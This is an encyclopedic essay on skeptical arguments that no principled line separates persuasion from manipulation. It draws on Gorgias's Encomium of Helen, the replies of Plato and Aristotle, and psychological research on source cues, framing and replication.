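# Skeptical denials of a principled line between persuasion and manipulation

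## What the line between persuasion and manipulation is supposed to separate

Persuasion and manipulation are both ways of changing what someone thinks or does without forcing them. Most people and most writers on ethics take them to be different in kind. Persuading someone is usually acceptable, whereas calling an influence manipulative is usually a criticism. Medical ethicists widely hold that manipulation undermines a patient's consent, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), and political theorists worry that it does the same to the consent of voters. Critics of advertising and of the small changes in presentation known as "nudges" also appeal to the difference between persuasion and manipulation.

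Saying where the difference lies is harder. The philosopher Robert Noggle, who believes there is one, concedes that the line is "often obscure". In *Manipulation in Politics* (2021), he finds coercion and rational persuasion fairly easy to characterize but manipulation elusive. Skeptics hold that the line is obscure because no principled line exists, or none that could support the moral judgments people base on it.

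### A patient and a number

A patient is deciding whether to have an operation, and her surgeon tells her that 90 percent of patients survive it. It would be equally true to say that 10 percent die, but some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation when they hear the survival rate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the question of whether a surgeon who exploits this effect manipulates the patient.

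Suppose the surgeon makes two more choices of a kind every adviser makes. She describes the relief the operation brings but doesn't mention the slow recovery, and she speaks warmly, as someone on the patient's side. She sincerely thinks the operation is best, and the patient agrees to it.

Nobody has lied or threatened anyone, and the patient has heard a fact that bears directly on her decision. Yet the wording, the selection of facts and the tone may all have helped get her to agree. The surgeon could not have avoided such choices, because she has to state the risk in some form, and if she gives both figures, one has to come first.

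### The terms

Writers use "persuasion" in a narrow and a broad sense. The narrow sense excludes manipulation by definition. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, take persuasion to mean offering reasons that the other person can think about and evaluate. McKenna (2025), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Persuasion*, begins with a definition by the communication scholar Daniel O'Keefe that seems broader. Under this definition, a persuader intentionally and successfully influences someone's mental state through communication while that person keeps "some measure of freedom". But McKenna takes the freedom condition to exclude coercion, indoctrination and manipulation. Brown (2024), in *‘Sneaky’ Persuasion in Public Health Risk Communication*, objects that narrow definitions leave out much of what people ordinarily call persuasive, and sees no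 use in insisting that persuasion and manipulation exclude each other.

The narrow sense of "persuasion" is poorly suited to the dispute with the skeptics because it makes "all persuasion is partly manipulative" false by definition. This report therefore uses the broad sense, in which persuasion is intentionally changing someone's beliefs, attitudes or actions by communication, without force or threats. This leaves open whether a given piece of persuasion is manipulative, so the disputed line is between manipulative and non-manipulative persuasion.

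Some of what people call manipulation involves no persuasion. A party that redraws electoral districts to its own advantage can win without changing any voter's mind. Noggle calls such tactics situational manipulation and distinguishes them from psychological manipulation, which influences the target's state of mind. The surgeon's conduct, if it is manipulation, is psychological, as are nearly all the cases that concern the skeptics.

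Coercion is influence by force or threats. Sunstein's examples of coercers in *Manipulation* (2025) include the police, an armed thief, and an employer who will fire anyone unwilling to work on Saturdays. Susser and colleagues define coercion more generally as constraining someone's options until the only rational course left is the one the coercer wants. The surgeon would have coerced her patient if she had threatened to stop treating her.

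Lying also differs from deception. A liar says something she does not believe, intending someone else to believe it. Deception, on the standard definition that Sunstein reports, is intentionally causing a false belief, and it does not require a false statement. A company that advertises a ticket at "just $199" and does not mention fees that raise the price to $299 has deceived its customers without lying to them. The surgeon has not lied, but whether she has deceived her patient depends on what the patient now believes about the recovery and whether the surgeon intended that belief.

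Rational persuasion is changing someone's mind only by giving reasons, which the person recognizes as reasons and acts on. McKenna quotes a more exact definition by the philosophers Thomas Mitchell and Thomas Douglas. Let A be the speaker, B the listener and α some attitude, such as being in favour of the operation. A rationally persuades B to adopt α if:

1. A brings it about that B adopts α;
2. A does so only by giving B reasons for adopting α;
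3. B adopts α on the basis of recognizing at least some of those reasons;
4. A intends all of the above.

The first condition requires rational persuasion to succeed, so a surgeon whose patient stays unmoved has only tried to persuade. The third covers cases like one McKenna describes, in which you argue for higher taxes and your listener then does some research and comes to agree with you for reasons she found there. You caused her to change her mind, but not through the reasons you gave. The fourth rules out accidents.

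Most of the trouble comes from the word "only" in the second condition. The survival rate is a reason to have the operation, but the surgeon's warmth is not a reason of that kind. If the warmth helped persuade the patient, the condition fails, however good the reason was. The wording of the survival rate raises a subtler problem, because "90 percent survive" and "10 percent die" report the same fact. If the patient would have refused on hearing the second sentence, then something besides the fact moved her when she heard the first. However, the definition uses "if", not "only if", so an influence that fails one of the conditions may still be rational persuasion of some less obvious sort, and nothing in the definition makes it manipulative.

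Another question is what counts as giving a reason. McKenna imagines a film about factory farming with hardly any narration. The film-makers never say that the treatment of the animals is wrong, and the film is powerful partly because they don't, but they still seem to have given viewers reasons to think it is wrong. A viewer who changes her mind may be responding just as rationally as someone who has read the same reasons set out as premises and a conclusion. McKenna therefore distinguishes the persuader's method from the rationality of the resulting change of mind, and uses "rational persuasion" to describe the method.

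Non-rational influence is influence through something other than the merits of the reasons given, such as tone, order, wording or mood. The term is not a criticism, and it does not mean "irrational". For example, a calm voice may help a frightened patient follow the facts and make an excellent decision.

Manipulation, the disputed term, is usually first described as influence that is neither coercion nor rational persuasion and that people generally find objectionable. Even this description is contested, because people can manipulate others by giving them reasons. Brown discusses a doctor who spends a long time on the virtues of assistive technologies and very little on their drawbacks, and a drug leaflet that lists a 25 percent lower risk of heart attack against a 0.1 percent risk of liver injury. Both numbers may be correct, but they can't be compared directly, because the benefit is relative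 to the patient's existing risk and the harm is absolute. If 4 people in 100 would otherwise have a heart attack, a 25 percent reduction spares one of them. Brown would call this sort of communication persuasive and allow that it may also be manipulative.

Most definitions of manipulation belong to one of three families, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's rough sorting:

- Manipulation bypasses reason, for instance by working on people without their noticing.
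- Manipulation is trickery, which leads people into a false belief, an unfitting emotion or some other faulty state of mind.
- Manipulation is pressure that stops short of coercion, as when someone nags or sulks until they get their way.

All three have trouble with counterexamples, and each picks out something different in the surgeon's conduct. The choice of "survive" over "die" may have had its effect unnoticed. Silence about the recovery may have left a false impression. The surgeon's warmth may have made it awkward to refuse. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King used a similar example in 1986, in which it is awkward to turn down a drug when the doctor has made it clear that he will be upset.

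### Which influences, and why they are wrong

People who argue about the surgeon may be arguing about either of two questions that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes. The identification question is how to tell manipulative influences from others, and the evaluation question is when manipulation is wrong and why. Answering one doesn't settle the other. One observer might say that the surgeon manipulated her patient and was right to, since the operation saved the patient's life. Another might say that the surgeon didn't manipulate her patient but still did wrong, because doctors owe their patients an account of the recovery.

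Few philosophers think manipulation is always wrong. More think it is wrong *pro tanto*, meaning that it always counts against an act but can be outweighed by other considerations. On that view, a surgeon who saves a life by using slanted wording would still have done better to save it with plain wording. Others treat the wrongness of manipulation as a presumption that can lapse entirely, as it seems to for a feint in football, leaving no moral reason to avoid the trick.

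Harm, the most obvious explanation of why manipulation is wrong, does not fit the surgeon's case well, because the patient may be better off. A second explanation is that manipulation undermines the patient's autonomy, her capacity to decide for herself. Claudia Mills makes the related claim that a manipulator is interested in reasons as "causal levers" and will use a bad reason as readily as a good one. Sophie Gibert doubts that the wrongness of manipulation needs a special explanation. She thinks that wrongful manipulation is wrong only because it infringes some other right, and that we can settle the important moral questions without defining manipulation.

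How we define manipulation limits what we can say about whether it is wrong, and vice versa. If manipulation is every influence besides coercion and rational persuasion, and manipulation is always wrong, then only rational persuasion (and perhaps sometimes coercion) is ever permissible. A surgeon would then be wrong to use a kind voice to win her patient over. Hardly anyone would accept this, so at least one of the two suppositions must be rejected.

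### What a principled line would have to do

A principled line between persuasion and manipulation rests on features of the influence itself, applies equally to every speaker and cause, and explains why the two differ morally.

One requirement is neutrality about the cause. We must be able to classify an influence as persuasion or manipulation without first deciding whether the cause it serves is good. If a colleague who thinks the operation is a mistake tells the same patient, truthfully and in a grave voice, that 10 percent die, a neutral line treats the two doctors alike, whichever of them is right about the operation. Sunstein takes a similar approach when he proposes to define manipulation before judging when it is wrong, though he adds that his definitions will contain something like an account of why it is presumptively wrong.

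There must also be real cases on both sides of the line. Someone could call every actual conversation manipulative and count only an imaginary exchange between perfect reasoners as persuasion. That use of the word might be consistent, but it wouldn't help a patient tell which of two surgeons is dealing fairly with her.

The line between persuasion and manipulation has to explain a moral difference, which many clear boundaries don't do. Spoken advice, for example, is easy to distinguish from written advice in nearly every case, but nobody would think worse of a surgeon for giving advice aloud. Whatever marks an influence as manipulative has to be part of what people can reasonably object to in it, even if a stronger consideration sometimes outweighs the objection.

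Finally, the line must hold for every speaker. If the surgeon's phrasing is manipulative when a salesman for the implant's manufacturer uses it, it is also manipulative when she does, other things being equal. Other things may not be equal, because a speaker's role changes what listeners expect. Brown points out that customers expect a used-car salesman to stress a car's qualities and pass over its flaws, while someone selling a car to a good friend ought to be more candid. The same silence can therefore mislead the friend but not the customer. A rule can take account of these expectations and still apply to everybody, but not if it excuses the salesman because we like him or because he votes as we do.

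None of this requires the line between persuasion and manipulation to be sharp. A defender can admit hard cases, perhaps including the surgeon, as long as there are also clear cases of each and a reason why they differ.

### Six ways of denying it

Skeptics attack these requirements at different points.

- The ubiquity objection holds that non-rational influence is present in all persuasion and so cannot mark off manipulation, which, if non-rational influence is the mark, leaves no real cases on the innocent side.
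- A second denial holds that no truth or value stands apart from what people have been persuaded to accept, so that whoever calls a belief faulty or a reason bad has already sided with one cause, and neutrality is lost.
- The vagueness objection holds that influence varies by degrees along several dimensions, so that there is no boundary to find: it threatens the claim that cases fall on two sides, and also the moral explanation, since, as Jongepier and Klenk (2022), in *Online manipulation*, observe, without an element common to all manipulation there cannot be the same moral reason against all of it.
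- Others say that manipulation is a moralized concept, one that applies only to what somebody has already judged wrong, as "murder" means wrongful killing, in which case the verdict comes before the classification and the classification cannot explain it.
- A political version holds that "manipulation" and "propaganda" are names people give to their opponents' persuasion and withhold from their own, which is an attack on the demand for one rule for every speaker.
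- The newest denial concerns AI systems: if manipulation requires an intention, as most accounts assume, and a machine has none, then the same sentences with the same effect would be manipulative from a person and not from a chatbot, and the line again fails to hold for every speaker.

These skeptical claims do not form a single position, and some are hard to combine. The claim that all persuasion is partly non-rational relies on a distinction between the merits of a reason and everything else that moves a listener. A skeptic who rejects every standard of truth and good reasons has given up that distinction. The claim that manipulation is a moralized concept is weaker than either. Someone who holds it can accept a real difference between right and wrong ways of influencing a patient, and deny only that the word "manipulation" helps us identify it.

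## Gorgias on speech as a drug, and the ancient replies

The sophists were professional teachers who toured the Greek cities in the fifth century BC, and many taught public speaking. One of the most famous, Gorgias of Leontini, argued that people who are persuaded to do something are no more responsible for it than people who are forced to do it by violence. He made the argument in a speech defending Helen of Troy, whom poets had long blamed for the Trojan War because she left her husband for Paris.

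In George Kennedy's translation of *Gorgias' Encomium of Helen* (1972), Gorgias lists four possible causes of Helen's departure: the gods and fate willed it, someone took her by force, words won her over, or she fell in love. He argues that she is not to blame in any of these cases. A human being can't resist a god. A woman carried off by force deserves pity, and her abductor deserves punishment. Love is either a god, whom she could not have resisted, or a human affliction, and so a misfortune.

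The order of the cases helps Gorgias. Engler (2025) points out in *Helen's argumentative coherence and the didactic element of Gorgias' rhetoric* that the cases of the gods and of force rest on the common but unstated opinion that nobody is responsible for what they do under coercion. Once his listeners have accepted these easy cases, Gorgias presents speech and love as further kinds of violence.

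### How speech is supposed to compel

Gorgias calls speech "a powerful lord" that does divine work with a tiny, invisible body. It can stop fear and create joy, and people who listen to poetry shudder and weep at the fortunes of strangers. With the unstated opinion supplied, his argument about Helen runs as follows:

1. Nobody is to blame for what another compels her to do. The blame belongs to whoever compels her.
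2. People don't remember all of the past, grasp all of the present or foresee the future, so on most subjects most of them rely on opinion, which is "slippery and insecure".
3. Speech replaces one opinion with another, and it alters the soul as drugs alter the body.
4. Speech that alters someone's soul in this way compels her.
5. So if speech persuaded Helen to go to Troy, she is not to blame, and her persuader is.

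The passage that should support the fourth step is badly damaged in the manuscripts. In Kennedy's version, persuasion has the form of necessity but not the same power. Futter (2011), in *Gorgias and the Psychology of Persuasion*, prefers Hermann Diels's reconstruction, in which persuasion lacks the outward form of necessity but has the same power. Brian Donovan's 1999 translation leaves gaps where the Greek makes no sense. All three agree on the conclusion a few lines later, that the persuader does wrong just as someone who uses force does, and that people are wrong to blame the person persuaded.

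Gorgias extends this beyond poets and seducers, with three examples of persuasion shaping the soul however the speaker likes. Astronomers replace one opinion with another and make incredible things seem true. In the law courts, a speech "written with art but not spoken with truth" sways a crowd. Philosophers, in their quick disputes, show how easily belief changes. Astronomers and philosophers use reasoned argument, but Gorgias doesn't exempt them, so on his account an astronomer with a good theory works on her listeners in the same way as Paris worked on Helen.

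Futter thinks Gorgias had a single mechanism in mind, in which a pleasing style makes listeners receptive and emotion then makes particular things appear to them as good, bad or frightening. On this reading, logical force is another appearance of this kind. For example, the conclusion that Brutus was taller than Anthony seems to fit the premises that Brutus was taller than Julius and Julius was taller than Anthony, much as one part of a painting fits another, and this sense of fit inclines us to believe the conclusion. Gorgias doesn't set this out himself. Futter infers it partly because Gorgias puts philosophers alongside courtroom speakers, and partly because he speaks of necessity, a word that earlier philosophers had used to mark a deductive inference.

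Even if Futter is right about Gorgias, a shared mechanism would not make all arguments equal. Futter's own contrasting example is the argument that Darwin's theory is true because it is possible. A charming speaker may make that inference seem to fit too, but anyone can show that it fails by applying it to something possible but false. The inference about Brutus's height passes every such check. Futter also allows for "logical illusions", in which a conclusion only seems to follow, and such illusions are possible only if some conclusions really do follow.

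### Testing the argument

The comparison with drugs helps Gorgias less than it seems to. The Greek word he uses, *pharmakon*, can mean a medicine or a poison, and he says that some drugs end disease while others end life. Likewise, he says, some speeches make their hearers bold, and others "drug and bewitch the soul with a kind of evil persuasion". So he thinks that all speech acts on the soul, but that only some of it does harm.

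But a difference in effect does not by itself draw a principled line between persuasion and manipulation. If we went by effects alone, the surgeon who says "90 percent survive" would have persuaded her patient if the operation went well and manipulated her if it went badly. Two doctors who disagreed about the operation would also disagree about which of them had manipulated the patient.

The comparison also suggests a difference that Gorgias does not mention, between giving a drug openly and giving it secretly. A doctor can hand a patient a labelled pill or hide the same pill in her food, and most people would object to the hidden pill even if it cured her. A defender of the line between persuasion and manipulation needs a difference like this one, which lies in the influence itself. It is harder to find in speech, because a speaker cannot easily label her tone of voice.

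The weakest step in Gorgias's argument is the move from saying that speech alters people to saying that it compels them. Futter distinguishes persuading someone that something is so from persuading her to do something. Beliefs are often involuntary. Someone who sees rain through the window can't help believing that it is raining, but we wouldn't say the rain coerced her. Helen may likewise have been unable to doubt what Paris told her about Troy and still have chosen to board the ship. Being unable to doubt him would not excuse her for leaving. To excuse her, Gorgias has to show that speech left her no choice about leaving, which the drug comparison merely assumes. A drug also works on a patient who has no idea what it is, while an argument has little effect on someone who doesn't follow it. Bustos de Lezica (2009) reports in *Comic and serious in Gorgias' Encomium of Helen* that the classicist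 Charles Segal found in the speech a suggestion that the persuaded person is an accomplice who lets herself be moved.

A similar problem arises with blame. Gorgias wants to transfer it from Helen to her persuader. But if somebody talked Paris into the voyage, he was compelled too, and the blame passes to whoever persuaded him. It stops only at a person whom nobody has persuaded of anything relevant, and there may be no such person.

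The argument also applies to Gorgias's own audience. Futter describes how the speech might work on them. Gorgias surrounds Helen with words for force and violence, which makes his listeners pity her. Their pity leads them to see her as a victim, and they mistake this for a judgment they reached independently. If that is how they come to acquit her, their verdict is no evidence that she is innocent. Gorgias could still be right, since people can come to believe a true theory through a trick. But he can't offer his argument as a reason to acquit Helen while claiming that arguments change minds only as drugs change bodies. He also begins by calling truth the proper quality of a speech and promising to prove the truth about Helen, but later claims that everyone who persuades does so by "molding a false argument".

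The speech did not overpower everyone. The orator Isocrates praised one writer's choice of Helen as a subject but complained that the supposed encomium was not an encomium. According to a note to the passage on Perseids, the writer was apparently Gorgias.

Gorgias may not have expected to overpower anyone. In the last line he calls the speech his "plaything" in Donovan's translation, or "a diversion to myself" in Kennedy's. Scholars interpret the speech very differently. Bustos de Lezica reports that Heinrich Gomperz thought it was nonsense with no positive theory in it, whereas Segal found a real theory of rhetoric with some psychological basis. She herself reads it as a mock encomium like Erasmus's *Praise of Folly*, in which a joke makes a serious point about the power of language. Barnes reads it as serious thought about how speech works. Kahn (1998), in *Gorgias (late 5th century BC)*,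 considers it a masterpiece of making a weak case seem strong. Engler notes that Gorgias's other surviving defence speech, on behalf of the hero Palamedes, presents an opposite view of human agency.

Gorgias therefore may not have believed that all persuasion is compulsion. His argument can be assessed whatever he believed. But if he meant the speech as an exercise, he was counting on some listeners to enjoy it and notice what was wrong with it, which they could not have done if speech were an irresistible drug.

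### Plato: knowledge, flattery and the study of souls

In Plato's *Gorgias*, the character Gorgias recalls going with his brother, a doctor, to see patients who refused to take a drug or submit to surgery. The doctor could not persuade them, but Gorgias could, using only rhetoric. He regards this skill as neutral, like skill in the martial arts, which people can use well or badly. However, he is soon led to agree that an orator must know right from wrong, and that he will teach this to any pupil who doesn't (*The Sophists*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2011).

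Before Gorgias says any of this, Socrates has already distinguished belief from knowledge. There can be false beliefs but no false knowledge, so persuasion that produces only belief is different from persuasion that produces knowledge. An arithmetic teacher also persuades her pupils, but they end up knowing something. Gorgias concedes that in courts and assemblies his art produces only belief.

This reply rightly focuses on the premise about human ignorance. Gorgias implies in the *Encomium* that speech would not have the same power over people who knew the past, the present and the future. If so, a speaker who informs her listeners reduces her power to move them as she likes. A surgeon who explains how slow the recovery will be is then doing something different in kind from one who stays vague about it.

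Socrates' distinction between persuasion that gives knowledge and persuasion that gives only belief would count too much as manipulation. A patient who can't check the survival figures for herself gets at best a well-founded belief, even from a scrupulous surgeon. Socrates himself observes that nobody could teach a large crowd about important matters in a short time, so every courtroom speech, even an honest one, would count as manipulative. A sincerely mistaken adviser also fails to give knowledge, but she has not manipulated anyone.

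Later in the dialogue Socrates makes a harsher charge, that rhetoric is a form of flattery. He says rhetoric stands to justice as cookery stands to medicine. The cook serves whatever tastes good without considering whether it is healthy, and can't explain its effects. Socrates adds that if a cook and a doctor had to compete before a jury of children over who knew more about good food, the doctor would starve.

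The charge of flattery identifies something people do object to in a speaker, indifference to whether her words do the listener any good. It fits a salesman who praises a customer's taste better than a doctor who frightens a patient out of an operation, because the doctor offers nothing pleasant. The charge also depends on knowing what is good for the soul, and people disagree about that far more than about diet. Even in the dialogue, it doesn't cover all rhetoric. Socrates allows that an orator might try to make citizens better whether or not they enjoyed it, though he doubts that anyone has seen such an orator.

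In the *Phaedrus*, Plato describes what such an orator would need to know. Socrates defines rhetoric as leading souls with words and, like Gorgias, compares it to medicine. Someone who knows which drugs warm the body, cool it or make it vomit isn't a doctor unless they also know whom to give them to, when, and how much. Similarly, a real orator must know the truth about her subject, the different kinds of soul, and which kinds of speech persuade each of them and why.

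The *Phaedrus* gives a better account of skilled persuasion than the *Gorgias*, but it doesn't separate persuasion from manipulation. A surgeon who can tell which patients respond to warmth and which to statistics can use that knowledge to help them understand the risks or to bypass their doubts. Requiring the speaker to know the truth doesn't exclude the manipulator either. Socrates argues that anyone who wants to mislead others without being misled must know exactly how things resemble and differ from each other, so a competent deceiver needs the truth as much as an honest speaker does. To exclude the deceiver, Plato has to add a requirement about the speaker's aim, as he does when Socrates says that a sensible person will take all this trouble to please the gods rather than other people.

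### Protagoras and Aristotle: better results and better purposes

Protagoras, an older contemporary of Gorgias, taught that "man is the measure of all things". In the *Theaetetus*, Plato takes this to mean that whatever seems so to a person is so for that person, and has Socrates defend the view on Protagoras's behalf. Food tastes bitter to a sick man and pleasant to a healthy one, and neither is mistaken. A doctor uses drugs to change the worse condition into the better one, and the sophist does the same with words. A wise speaker therefore replaces people's beliefs with better ones, but not truer ones.

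Protagoras's view accepts most of what Gorgias says about speech and locates the difference in the result. But someone has to decide which results are better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a city that thinks it right to pursue only its own interests, until an orator persuades it that respecting treaties would serve it better in the long run. The example assumes a fact about the city's long-term interest that doesn't depend on how things seem to the city. If there is such a fact, people can be wrong about what benefits them, and Protagoras has given up the claim that nobody is mistaken. If there isn't, "better" can only mean that people prefer their new opinion once they have it.

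The patient's own later judgment does have some appeal as a test, because it respects her point of view. Unfortunately a thorough manipulator would pass it. If the surgeon's phrasing leads the patient both to agree to the operation and to feel grateful for the advice, her gratitude can't show that the advice was fair. (The defence may not have been Protagoras's own, since Plato composed it for him. More recent thinkers have also made truth depend on persuasion, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Sophists (Ancient Greek)* notes affinities between the sophists and postmodernism.)

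Aristotle says in the *Rhetoric* that purpose, not ability, makes someone a sophist. The same art recognizes both what is persuasive and what only appears to be, just as the study of argument covers both real and apparent deductions. He grants that an unjust speaker could do great harm with rhetoric, but replies that the same is true of strength, health, wealth and military command. He also remarks that ordinary usage calls honest and dishonest orators by the same name.

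The appeal to purpose explains how two people with the same knowledge of souls can differ so much morally, which the *Phaedrus* could not explain. Whether it gives us a principled line depends on which purposes count. If a sophist is anyone who argues for a bad cause, we have to settle which causes are bad before we can classify a speech, and the line is no longer neutral. Aristotle's comparison with real and apparent deductions suggests a narrower reading, on which a sophist knowingly passes off a bad argument as a good one, as an advocate for either side can do. On this reading, the surgeon would be a sophist if she chose "90 percent survive" to make the evidence look stronger than she knew it to be, but not if she was simply reporting the figure in the usual form.

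The narrower reading is the most defensible of the ancient replies, but it has problems. Listeners usually can't see a speaker's purpose. Someone who sincerely repeats a sophist's bad argument is not a sophist, although she misleads her listeners just as badly. It is also unclear what the test implies for a speaker that may have no purposes, which is a difficulty for those who compare AI systems to sophists.

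Aristotle relies on more than purpose. He treats argument as a means of persuasion distinct from the speaker's character and the audience's emotions, and compares stirring up a juror's anger or pity to bending a ruler before using it. He also holds that people are most fully persuaded when they think something has been demonstrated. If Gorgias was wrong to group philosophers with poets and seducers, it is largely because argument can persuade people in this distinct way. But whether it ever does so without help from character or emotion is a psychological question that we can't answer through logic.

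## Psychological evidence that arguments never work by reason alone

Since the 1950s, social psychologists have tried to measure how much arguments and other influences each contribute to persuasion, usually by giving different people messages that differ in only one feature. They have found that a speaker's credentials, or the use of "survive" instead of "die", can affect people even when they are thinking carefully. These results support the ubiquity objection because they suggest that arguments never persuade by reason alone.

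### Two routes to a changed mind

Much of this research draws on two theories from around 1980. Richard Petty and John Cacioppo's elaboration likelihood model distinguishes a central route to persuasion, in which people change their minds by thinking about the arguments, from a peripheral route, in which they rely on cues such as the speaker's expertise or attractiveness. "Elaboration" is their word for thinking about the arguments, and it comes in degrees. People elaborate more when the issue affects them personally or when they enjoy thinking, a trait psychologists call "need for cognition". They elaborate less when something distracts them.

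Shelly Chaiken's heuristic-systematic model has a similar pair of processes. In systematic processing, people try to understand all the information they have. In heuristic processing, they apply simple rules such as "experts know best" or "consensus implies correctness". Chaiken and Ledgerwood (2015), in *A Theory of Heuristic and Systematic Information Processing*, explain that people prefer to save effort, so they try the simple rules first. If those leave them less confident than they want to be, they think harder, if they can, until they are confident enough.

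The patient deciding about an operation wants to be very confident, which should make her think hard about what the surgeon tells her. But she may know little medicine and have only a few minutes, so thinking may not give her the confidence she wants. In that case, according to the model, she will rely on the surgeon's authority, however much she cares about the decision.

Neither theory divides people into those who reason and those who follow cues. Chaiken and Ledgerwood present their model as distinctive in allowing both processes to happen at once. However, Kruglanski and Thompson (1999), who reject both models, report in *Persuasion by a Single Route* that the elaboration likelihood model also expects some joint influence at most points between no thought and complete thought. In Chaiken's model, a cue that agrees with the arguments can add to their effect, and careful thought can override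 a cue that conflicts with them. If the arguments are ambiguous, the cue can also change how people judge them, so careful thought doesn't protect against it.

### The same tape from Princeton and from a high school

In an early experiment, Chaiken (1980) gave students a message with either two or six arguments, from a likeable or an unlikeable speaker. The number of arguments swayed students who were highly involved in the issue, and the speaker's likeability swayed the others. But students could notice that a message had six arguments without thinking about any of them, so the number may have been a superficial cue, as likeability was.

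Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981), in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, avoided this problem by keeping the number of arguments at eight. They told 145 undergraduates at the University of Missouri that the university was considering changes of policy, and asked them to rate the broadcast quality of a recording. In every recording the same man argued that seniors should have to pass a comprehensive exam before graduating. The experimenters varied three things:

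- Half the students heard that any changes would begin the next year, and half that they would begin in ten years, when none of them would be affected.
- Half heard that the tape was based on a report by a commission chaired by a Princeton professor, and half that a high-school class had written the report.
- Half heard strong arguments, such as evidence that the exams had reversed falling test scores elsewhere. The rest heard weak ones, for example that a friend of the author had taken such an exam and now had a prestigious academic job.

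The scores below are standardized, and higher scores mean more support for the exams. Eighteen students who heard no recording averaged −0.18.

| Students and arguments | Expert source | Non-expert source |
|---|---|---|
| Affected, strong arguments | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Affected, weak arguments | −0.38 | −0.58 |
| Unaffected, strong arguments | 0.40 | −0.12 |
| Unaffected, weak arguments | 0.25 | −0.64 |

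On average across the cells, strong arguments raised support by about 1.1 points among the affected students, and the expert source raised it by about 0.1. Among the unaffected students, the expert source raised support by about 0.7 points and strong arguments by about 0.3. Only the larger difference in each group was statistically significant.

The affected students come close to what defenders of rational persuasion have in mind, since it made little difference to them whether the arguments came from Princeton or from teenagers. But with about 18 students in each of the eight conditions, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect, so it doesn't show that the source had no influence on them. The evidence that expertise mattered more to the unaffected students was also weak, only just reaching the usual threshold of significance (F = 3.92, p < .05).

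Petty and colleagues chose the experiment's "strong" arguments because they had made students in an earlier test think mainly favourable thoughts, and the weak ones because they had mainly provoked objections. Most people would agree that test scores are better evidence than a friend's career, but the experiment measured sensitivity to arguments that students find convincing, rather than to arguments selected for their logic.

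The 1981 experiment may not even have separated arguments from cues. The students rated the author's qualifications on an 11-point scale. Telling them he was an expert raised the average rating from 5.7 to 6.8, while giving him strong arguments raised it from 4.9 to 7.6. *On the Interplay between Heuristic and Systematic Processes in Persuasion* proposes that listeners sometimes judge the arguments, infer from them that the speaker is an expert, and then trust the expert. The results are compatible with this sequence, in which a good argument persuades partly by making its author look trustworthy.

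### When the evidence is ambiguous

Chaiken and Maheswaran (1994), in *Heuristic processing can bias systematic processing*, looked for cases in which a cue affects careful thought itself. Their participants read a favourable description of an invented telephone answering machine, the XT-100, attributed either to *Consumer Reports*, a magazine that tests products, or to a promotional pamphlet by the discount chain Kmart. The arguments were strong, weak or an ambiguous mixture. Some participants believed their opinions would carry a lot of weight and the machine would be sold in their area, while others believed their individual opinions were unimportant and it would be sold elsewhere.

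Participants who thought the task unimportant followed the source and ignored the quality of the arguments. When the task seemed important and the arguments were clear, participants followed the arguments, and the source mattered only if it agreed with them. Citing *Consumer Reports* as the source made strong arguments more persuasive but did not make weak ones persuasive.

The result that helps the skeptic comes from participants who thought the task important and read the ambiguous description. The thoughts they wrote down showed that they had considered its content. But those who believed it came from *Consumer Reports* had more favourable thoughts about the machine than those who believed it came from Kmart, and these thoughts influenced their opinions. The source also affected their opinions directly. If asked why they liked the XT-100, these participants could have given reasons from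 the text without realizing that they would have read it differently if they had believed it came from the other source.

Medical decisions often involve ambiguous evidence. A patient may hear that an operation usually works but that recovery is slow and complications are possible. If she trusts the surgeon, she may see the complications as minor while believing that she has weighed them for herself.

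### Survival, mortality and the physicians

In both experiments the cue was separate from the facts. In *On the Elicitation of Preferences for Alternative Therapies* (1982), Barbara McNeil, Stephen Pauker, Harold Sox and Amos Tversky instead changed only how the facts were worded. They asked 238 patients with various chronic conditions, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians to imagine they had lung cancer and choose between surgery and radiation.

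Surgery was riskier than radiation at first but offered a better chance of living five years. In the survival wording, 90 of every 100 surgical patients lived through the operation and its aftermath, 68 were alive after a year and 34 after five years. For radiation, the figures were 100, 77 and 22. Other participants read the same information stated as deaths, with 10 of every 100 patients dying during surgery or its aftermath and none dying during radiation treatment.

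Among participants who saw these figures and knew which treatment was which, 18 percent chose radiation after reading the survival wording and 44 percent after reading the mortality wording. The wording affected physicians at least as much, with 16 percent choosing radiation after the survival wording and 50 percent after the mortality wording.

Physicians know that if 90 patients in 100 survive, 10 die. These participants also had the one-year and five-year figures, which is more information than a patient has when her surgeon gives her a single number. If the wording can still move a third of them from one treatment to another, knowing the subject does not make people immune to its influence. But they were choosing a treatment for a disease they did not have, so the experiment does not show how strongly wording affects people whose lives depend on the choice.

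### What has replicated

None of these experiments should carry much weight alone, since psychologists have had trouble repeating many well-known results from the same period. FORRT, an open-science group, lists attempts to replicate studies from the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*, but its list has no entry for the 1981 or the 1994 experiment. That doesn't count against them, but it means that most of the replication evidence concerns related studies.

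The best tested of these is a 1983 study by Cacioppo, Petty and Katherine Morris, who found that argument quality made more difference to people with a high need for cognition. According to FORRT's *Effects of need for cognition on message evaluation, recall, and persuasion*, the Many Labs 3 project repeated the study in 2016 with 2,365 participants. The participants found strong arguments more compelling than weak ones, but argument quality explained only about 3 percent of the variation not explained by other factors, and need for cognition did not reliably change its effect.

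Petty and two colleagues responded with a revised procedure that did produce the original pattern. Ebersole, Alaei and colleagues (2017) tried the revised procedure on 1,219 people in nine places in *Observe, Hypothesize, Test, Repeat*. They found the same pattern, but it was much weaker than in Petty's data, and they could not confirm that the revised procedure worked better than the one that had failed.

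At least one prediction about how cues combine has held up less well. An earlier study had suggested that speakers persuade best when their confidence does not match their expertise, as when an expert sounds unsure. A 2024 replication by Løhre and colleagues found no sign of this, and FORRT's *Believe Me, I Have No Idea What I'm Talking About* records it as a failed replication. Experts were slightly more persuasive when they sounded certain (d = 0.28).

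The evidence on framing is stronger for hypothetical choices than for real ones. In 2014 Richard Klein and colleagues repeated Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's experiment in which people choose between two responses to an epidemic, described in terms of either lives saved or lives lost. Across 36 samples, the wording affected people's choices, but less than in the original study. Elie Akl and colleagues concluded in a Cochrane review, *Framing of health information messages* (2011), that positive or negative framing may have little if any consistent effect on health behaviour.

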